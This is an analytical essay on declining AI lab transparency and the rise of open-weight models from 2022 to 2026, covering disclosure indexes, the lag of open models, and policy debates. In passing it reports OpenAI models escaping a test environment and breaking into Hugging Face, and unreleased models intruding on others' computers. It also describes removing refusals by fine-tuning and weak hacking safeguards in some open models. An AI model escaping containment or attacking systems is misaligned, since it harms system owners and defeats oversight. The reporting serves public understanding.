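### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and fine-tuned using people's ratings of its answers. It omitted the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, how the dataset was built, and other details of the architecture and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

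OpenAI listed competition first in that sentence, though it had not mentioned competition in its Charter as a reason to publish less. Brundage and colleagues had feared that companies would cite misuse to hide a competitive motive, but OpenAI at least stated both reasons.

The "GPT-4 Technical Report" ran to nearly 100 pages with its system card (a document on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards). OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which the model placed in about the top 10% of test takers. The company also reported an impressive forecast, but gave competitors little detail they could use.

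To make this forecast, OpenAI trained small models by the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c* to the results. Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, *C* is the computing used in training, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. However, the published graph shows computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 took. Competitors learned that such forecasts were possible, which was useful, but they would have to run their own experiments to make one.

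OpenAI disclosed a few facts about GPT-4's training data, mostly where they affected test scores. It had deliberately included part of the training set for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and had accidentally included portions of another test collection. OpenAI also said it would share further technical details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

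Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision that month in an interview with the technology news site The Verge. He said competition was the more important reason at the time, and safety would matter more as models became more capable. He said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier openness, and predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

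This confession is slightly puzzling, given Sutskever's 2016 email to Musk. If he had always meant the openness to be temporary, he could have ended it without admitting a mistake. Perhaps he thought OpenAI should have ended it sooner. His ranking of the two reasons is more useful, and I see no reason to doubt it, since naming safety as the main one would have been more flattering.

The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about four of its models when it announced them. The last, o3, is a step-by-step reasoning model released in April 2025 with a system card but no technical paper.

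| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld | Withheld |
| Architecture | Layers and width | Layers, width and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" | Withheld |
| Data | Source and filtering described, dataset withheld | Five sources with sizes and shares, books unidentified | Public and licensed data | Broad types of source |
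| Training compute | Not stated | Stated | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training method | Outline, few settings | Detailed settings | Outline only | Outline only |
| Weights | Smallest version at first, all by November | Withheld, API access | Withheld, API access | Withheld, API access |
| Safety tests | None in the paper, studies later that year | Studies of bias and of fake news articles | System card | System card |

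OpenAI disclosed the most technical detail with GPT-3, although it did not release the model's weights. Three years later, it stopped publishing most such detail all at once. Over the same period, it came to publish much more about safety testing.

### Google's limits on publication

Google had begun to restrict its publications before the GPT-4 report came out. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told his staff in February to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Dean's instruction came about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Also in May, Google published a report on PaLM 2 that left out the model's size and the details of its architecture. It had given both for the first PaLM a year earlier.

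Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its Brain team. In April 2025, seven current and former researchers there described further limits on publishing, including stricter reviews and more bureaucracy, according to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic summary of an Ars Technica story. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and several people had to approve a paper before publication.

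The company had also reportedly blocked a paper indicating that Gemini, Google's main model, was less capable and less safe than GPT-4. It blocked another about security flaws in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would take it as an attack. A source close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block security research and gives other firms time to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

A six-month delay in publication protects a method while it is new, and everyone can use it afterward. Blocking an unflattering comparison, however, keeps the public from learning how safe a product is, even though publishing it would give competitors nothing to copy. If the unnamed researchers were right about the Gemini paper, neither fear of misuse nor the protection of trade secrets explains the decision to block it.

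Some researchers left over the new rules, and one told reporters that being unable to publish would end a research career. The recruitment pressure Bostrom had described was evidently real, but DeepMind seems to have decided that protecting its ideas mattered more than keeping the staff it might lose.

Researchers who leave a company can still criticise it in public, unless their contracts forbid it. In the autumn of 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause that barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then said it had dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires, but it did not change existing contracts. British law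 already voids such a clause where it would stop a whistleblower's protected disclosure, but one employee feared that the clause would intimidate people anyway.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities tried to measure how much developers across the industry disclosed about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many purposes. They wanted to find out whether developers were becoming more or less transparent over time.

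The researchers ask 100 questions about each company and award a point for each question the company has disclosed enough to answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions covered the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing and labour; 30 covered the model, its risks and its release; and 36 covered how people use it and what the company does about problems. Two researchers score each answer independently, and the company can then dispute the result.

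| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Range | Source of the information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The index's first two editions used the same questions, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports instead of relying on what was already public. Of the 19 developers they contacted, 14 submitted reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). On average, each of these companies disclosed new information relevant to 16.6 of the questions. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from asking companies for information, which then became public.

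The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added 55 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model did, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

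The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were scored for the first time. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, so their addition accounts for nearly half of the 17-point fall.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Cooperating raised scores, as companies gained almost ten points on average by responding to their initial results. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, even though both submitted reports in 2025.

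The clearest evidence that companies really did disclose less is that they stopped publishing facts they had once published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 calculations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model, even though it had the third-highest transparency score that year.

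A company can also get a high total while withholding a great deal, because every question counts equally. In 2023 OpenAI's score for GPT-4 was well above the mean, months after the company had withheld nearly every technical fact about the model. A company can earn points for its usage policies and complaint handling without telling another developer anything about how to build a model. Since 2025 it can also earn some by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

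The questions about resources come closest to what technical papers used to contain. The average company scored 9.2 out of 34 on them in 2025. IBM scored 34, Midjourney and the French company Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored no more than three each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

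Stanford's wider annual survey of the field found that the notable models of 2025 were most often released through an API and that few developers published their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The survey itself, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also describes a decline in transparency, but it uses the same transparency scores, so it does not confirm them independently.

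### Misuse, lawsuits, effort and rivalry

Developers keep weights private because they fear misuse. The same fear might explain some of their silence about methods, since a careless or malicious group with enough chips could follow a published recipe, as Yudkowsky had warned.

Concern about misuse does much less to explain why developers don't disclose their training data. A developer could name the newspapers and book collections it used without helping anyone attack a power station, and it could leave out any dangerous source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developers of open-weight models already let anyone download the finished models, so preventing misuse can hardly be their reason for withholding the data.

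Legal risk fits this pattern better. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its data sources. Writers sued Meta that July. Later the same month, Meta released Llama 2 with its weights, its size and the computing time used to train it, but described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Copyright suits can be expensive. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

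Sutskever gave The Verge a different explanation. He said that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. This is plausible, because choosing and filtering data takes skill that a competitor would like to copy. But a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes the secrecy to both competition and a wish to avoid liability. Fear of lawsuits can't explain everything OpenAI withheld, since disclosing the number of layers in GPT-4 would not expose it to any.

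The effort of writing reports explains very little of why developers disclose less, although one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare one. If effort were the main obstacle, small developers would disclose least. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five published summaries of training data, of the kind that European law now requires. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and from Swiss AI, a public research project. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summaries. OpenAI also left the parameter count, a single number, out of a report of nearly 100 pages.

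Commercial rivalry explains more of this secrecy than any other cause. It explains why Google told researchers to hold back papers soon after ChatGPT appeared, and why DeepMind's reported embargo covered strategic work on generative AI. It may even explain why papers left out electricity use, because anyone who knows how much energy the training used and which chips it ran on can estimate how much computing it took.

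If rivalry reduces disclosure, we would also expect companies outside the contest for the most capable model to disclose more, and they do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78 in the 2025 index. Their scores suggest that this kind of transparency suits firms with business customers, perhaps because those customers want to know what they are buying. One company that declined to take part had said it was unsuitable for such firms.

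Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* interprets the spread of scores differently, as a sign that each company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives. Both explanations could be true. IBM may care more about transparency than OpenAI does, but it also has less to lose by disclosing information.

A laboratory's motive for secrecy is hardest to judge when it withholds training methods. It might be protecting them from competitors, or it might be acting for safety, as Alexander's Dr. Good would in hiding his designs from Dr. Amoral. How the laboratory handles safety findings that are of little commercial use to anyone else is better evidence of its motive.

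### What laboratories still publish

OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to publish safety research, and the leading developers still publish a good deal of it. In 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* described at length how Anthropic's researchers had found millions of recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. Researchers in this field, called interpretability, try to explain what goes on inside a network. Outsiders could learn the technique but couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude without the weights. Google DeepMind avoided this problem the same year with Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for models whose weights anyone could download.

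The line between safety research and other research isn't always clear. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, using a method that came partly from a 2017 paper by safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted AI systems to learn what people preferred. The method also made chatbots far more useful, and therefore more profitable. MIRI had adopted its nondisclosure policy because it feared results with this sort of double use.

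Developers also publish test results, usually with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often said little about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, although such overlap can inflate a model's scores. The GPT-3 paper had devoted a whole section to this problem.

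## The spread of open-weight models, 2022–2026

While OpenAI and Google were publishing less about how they built their models, other developers began releasing trained models for free. Volunteers and academics did so first, then Meta, and by 2026 the best open-weight models came mostly from Chinese companies. Alexander, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried mainly about published ideas and code, but these developers were publishing weights, often while saying little about the training data.

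### From volunteers to Meta

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI the following year. Its volunteers wanted open versions of the models that OpenAI kept to itself. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers worked on, came out that July and was slightly larger than GPT-3. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B in August. They had published the first GLM weights in 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Their spin-off company, Z.ai, later built some of the strongest open models of 2026.

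Few people owned machines that could run models of that size. Meta's LLaMA, announced in February 2023, was much easier to run because Meta had applied DeepMind's Chinchilla result and trained fairly small models on a lot of text. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics card.

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get the weights without applying. Within weeks, a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make.

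In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, but it was still far behind the best closed model. That November, after OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, said that no open model came close even to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. The gap soon narrowed. Meta released Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, a little more than a year after GPT-4's release. An open equivalent of GPT-3 had taken 23 months.

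### Chinese developers and OpenAI's return

DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Less than two weeks later, someone asked Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it wasn't the company's highest priority.

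OpenAI changed its policy and released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 141. That is well below GPT-5, at 150, and also below an open model that Alibaba had released in July, at 146.

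| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | ECI | A leading closed model of the time |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | Meta | July 2023 | 113 | GPT-4, 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142 | o3, 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 141 | o3, 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158 |

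In the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 took the lead among open models. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and is by far the largest open-weight model. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than ten times the usual maximum size that Seger and colleagues gave in 2023. Very few people can run a model of that size, even if they are free to download it.

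Some of these companies also keep models closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, according to Epoch's list. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By October, Epoch was ranking it among the open-weight models.

Meta, which had done the most to popularise open weights, withheld the weights of Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026 that scores 155 on Epoch's index. In August it released a separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and so, like OpenAI and Alibaba, it was selling one model and giving another away.

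### Why companies give weights away

Training one of these models is expensive, and the developer gets no fee from people who run the weights on their own machines. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that the releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves. It attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, lax regulation, the prestige of open development, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else.

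The last of these explains a lot. A company whose model is second-best can't charge much for it, so it loses little by giving it away. In return it gets attention, developers who build on its model, and researchers who want their work to be seen. *Open Weight Durability* predicts that a Chinese laboratory would stop releasing its weights if it began to beat Claude and GPT. Meta's behaviour fits this prediction, since it closed its main model when it got near the front. However, a single policy change by one company is weak evidence, and Meta may have had other reasons.

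Other companies benefit from open models in the way Bostrom described, because they own something that the free product makes more valuable. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so every additional model can increase its sales, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that calls for open research and wants regulators to support open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in July 2024, writing that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models and that he wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's platform the way Meta's apps relied on Apple's phones.

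Chinese laboratories may also benefit from each other's releases. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* (aiproem) cites unnamed people in the industry who say that DeepSeek publishes a model close to the frontier and its competitors then close the remaining gap with further training. If so, DeepSeek is paying for much of the industry's research, and the supply of good open models depends heavily on one company's willingness to continue.

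### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's release alarmed American officials, some of whom were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

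According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Google had also signed. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's wariness of open models. Signing didn't oblige a company to release anything, since the letter mainly asked the government not to restrict open models and to help researchers and start-ups get computing power.

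The letter first argues that relying on a closed model leaves a hospital or factory dependent on a supplier who can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. An organization that has the weights can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and use the same version for as long as it likes. Start-ups and universities can build on a strong model that they could never have afforded to train. The letter also argues that the resulting competition among suppliers lowers prices and stops a few companies from controlling a technology that everybody uses.

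The signatories also argued for open models on safety grounds. They said that closed models can be misused, their servers can be broken into, and they may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Many people can test an open model, and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. An incident reported that month supported their argument. OpenAI's closed models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face, so its staff used open models on their own machines. One of these was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

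Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement on 27 July saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using them.

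Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with easily obtained materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them and repair a safeguard that fails. Once a developer releases the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone can train the refusals out of a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer.

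Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House had accused Moonshot of copying one of them to build K3, which, as The Next Web pointed out, was a direct commercial injury to Anthropic. Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on every side was hiding the difficult parts of the subject. None of these companies took a position that would cost it much, but readers can judge their arguments about viruses and lock-in without trusting the companies.

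The worry about China had also changed by 2026, when American start-ups were asking to keep using Chinese models. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, had surveyed the benefits and risks of open models after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It was concerned that rival states would use American models to get around limits on chip exports. It also expected the United States to benefit most from open development, because most of the people doing it lived there or in allied countries.

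### How much risk do open weights add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what someone could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They proposed that an analyst first identify a specific threat, then describe how serious it would be without open models and what defenses already exist. The analyst would then assess whether open models make the threat worse and how easily defenders could adapt, stating any assumptions. They concluded that most existing studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, and so could not establish how much risk open models added.

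This was a fair criticism of studies that find dangerous advice in a chatbot without checking whether the same advice is available in a library. But a low marginal risk in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk from much more capable models. Assessing each release separately can also be misleading. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little risk, even as the total keeps rising.

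OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came close to what Kapoor and colleagues wanted. Before releasing the weights, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. They reported that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 and that, compared with other open models, it might increase biological capability only slightly. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it was right to test an altered version, since anyone could alter the model after its release.

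Cybersecurity was different by 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

Kapoor's questions help in judging this result. The threat is specific. Skilled hackers could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, and the model makes this faster and cheaper. Defenders can respond by shipping updates faster. A closed model may be able to do the same work, but its provider can refuse and ban a customer who keeps trying. The study doesn't show that criminals are doing this, or how many of them a refusal would stop.

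Tests of other Chinese models suggest that their safeguards would stop very few people from misusing them. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack or trick it better than other Chinese open models did. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking at all, according to The Decoder. K3 was far behind the leading American models at such work. The added risk in hacking therefore seems real, though nobody has measured it in actual crimes. There is much less public evidence about the strongest open models' risks in biology.

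### How long a technical lead lasts

If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability some months after closed ones, defenders have those months to prepare. Epoch and AISI have both tried to measure this lag.

Epoch estimated that the best open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of these comparisons.

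That rule is generous, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading laboratories also have unreleased models, and Epoch can't score a model that too few public benchmarks cover. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

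AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI put less weight on this result because it had only a few such networks and none had active defenders. It had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. A long attempt cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared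 with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, and their estimates of its lag depended on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found the shortest lag.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
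| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Under 7 months |

The lag may not stay this short. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open models would match them. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its hacking index, was 6–7 months behind. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap had grown since July.

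### How capability spreads

Most companies that release open weights have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But followers need less computing to train a comparable model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and scores two points higher, took more than ten times as many, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch.

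Developers behind the leaders can still learn a great deal from published methods, even though the leaders publish less. Meta used DeepMind's Chinchilla findings in LLaMA less than a year after DeepMind published them. DeepSeek's R1 paper later outlined how to train a reasoning model. The most useful papers now often come from developers of open models, who publish details that OpenAI would not.

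People who change jobs also take knowledge with them, much of it tacit, and a company can't prevent this just by no longer publishing papers. Dario Amodei and other contributors to the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two contributors to the LLaMA paper left Meta in 2023 and founded Mistral with a researcher from DeepMind. Mistral released its first open model that September.

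Competitors sometimes discover a secret method independently. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek trained its own base model by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. This raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for American secondary school students from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so independent discovery may not be the whole explanation.

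Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, requires neither that model's weights nor knowledge of how it was trained. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained this small model by trial and reward, as it had trained R1, the training cost more and the model scored only 47%.

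Companies that sell access to a closed model find distillation hard to stop, because a distiller looks much like a heavy user. *The AI Loophole*, a blog post that draws on a February 2026 Anthropic post, describes more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, so companies usually object that distillers broke the terms of service (RedMonk, 2026). The July letter defended distillation as a normal technique and called for governments to act only against unlawful forms of it.

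Distillation helps a follower catch up but is a poor way to overtake, because the follower trains on answers from a model that already exists. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but no further. If he is right, closed laboratories shorten their own lead whenever they sell access to their best models.

### A lead of about six months

In Bostrom's example, a developer needed six months for safety work. A team with a year's lead could finish that work and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead could not. The measured lag of open models, roughly four to seven months, falls between those two leads. If a leading laboratory paused for six months, open models might catch up just as it was ready to resume.

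But such a laboratory would also have to consider its rivals' closed models, which are closer to its own than the open models are. In Epoch's data for the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 156 and 159, with overlapping error margins, while the best open model scored 152. If one of these laboratories paused, either of the others could overtake it long before an open model did.

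The leader has more time than these lags suggest, for two reasons. First, Epoch and AISI date a closed model from its release, and the laboratory may have had it for months by then. Second, if a laboratory pauses before releasing its newest model, followers cannot distil that model. They might then quickly approach the level of the last released model but find further progress much slower and more expensive. The lags come from a period when leaders kept releasing better models, so nobody knows how much a pause would slow followers.

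### Alexander's second thoughts

Scott Alexander warned in 2015 that open research would let an amoral developer win the race to build AI. By August 2026, when he published *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten, he had become neutral on open weights. He expected them to be unsustainable in the long run, but didn't think people worried about AI should use their political influence to push for a ban. Closed models were about six months ahead, which would give their developers some warning of what open models might later do.

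He reasoned that governments ignore threats until something goes wrong and then overreact. He expected criminals with open models to cause expensive but survivable damage, which would lead to a ban. Waiting for a small disaster is a bad plan against a superintelligence that hides its intentions, but he thought it reasonable against hackers and most bioterrorists, since bioterrorist attacks have usually killed nobody. He admitted that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the first AI-assisted attack might be huge.

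Alexander wrote in a footnote that he and other critics of OpenAI's plan hadn't known how important computing power and training were. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with the algorithm could then be their own frontier laboratory. He found the actual situation less frightening, because people with an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

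The first half of this is right about his own essay, in which he suggested that the hard engineering might be over by the time an AI was as clever as a cow. Not all early writers made this mistake. Hibbard replied to him in 2016 that only a few institutions would have the computing resources for the first human-level AI.

People regularly improve open-weight models, beginning with the Stanford team that turned LLaMA into a chatbot for under $600. Recent gains have been much bigger. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to additional training, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Someone else with the GLM-5.2 weights could in principle have tried the same, but Z.ai also had its own training data, code, engineers and chips, none of which come with the download.

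Open models can do some of this work themselves. One benchmark has an AI agent fine-tune four language models and then tests the results. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for GLM-5.2 and 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, a difference too small to be meaningful. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 therefore gets both a model and an assistant for modifying it that performs as well on this test as a leading closed model. The test covers only a limited form of improvement.

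Alexander's claim is more plausible if "improve" means surpassing the best closed models. No open-weight developer had clearly done that by late 2026, even with thousands of chips and other companies' weights to start from, so a hobbyist has very little chance. Dr. Amoral would need a data centre as well as the downloaded model. The remaining danger comes from companies and governments that already have data centres, because a free model close to the frontier saves them most of the cost of reaching it.

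## Withheld models and required disclosure, 2024–2026

Since 2024, the developers of the strongest closed models have withheld not only weights and training methods but also the text in which a model works through a problem. They have also reserved some abilities for vetted customers and used models before releasing them. When an unreleased model broke into someone else's computers, the owners sometimes did not hear about it for weeks. Over the same years, developers published longer safety documents, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York began to require some disclosure.

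### Reasoning that users can't read

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Such a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, trying approaches and correcting its mistakes. This greatly helped with mathematics. On the 2024 papers of a hard competition for American secondary school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Users saw the answer and the model's summary of its reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

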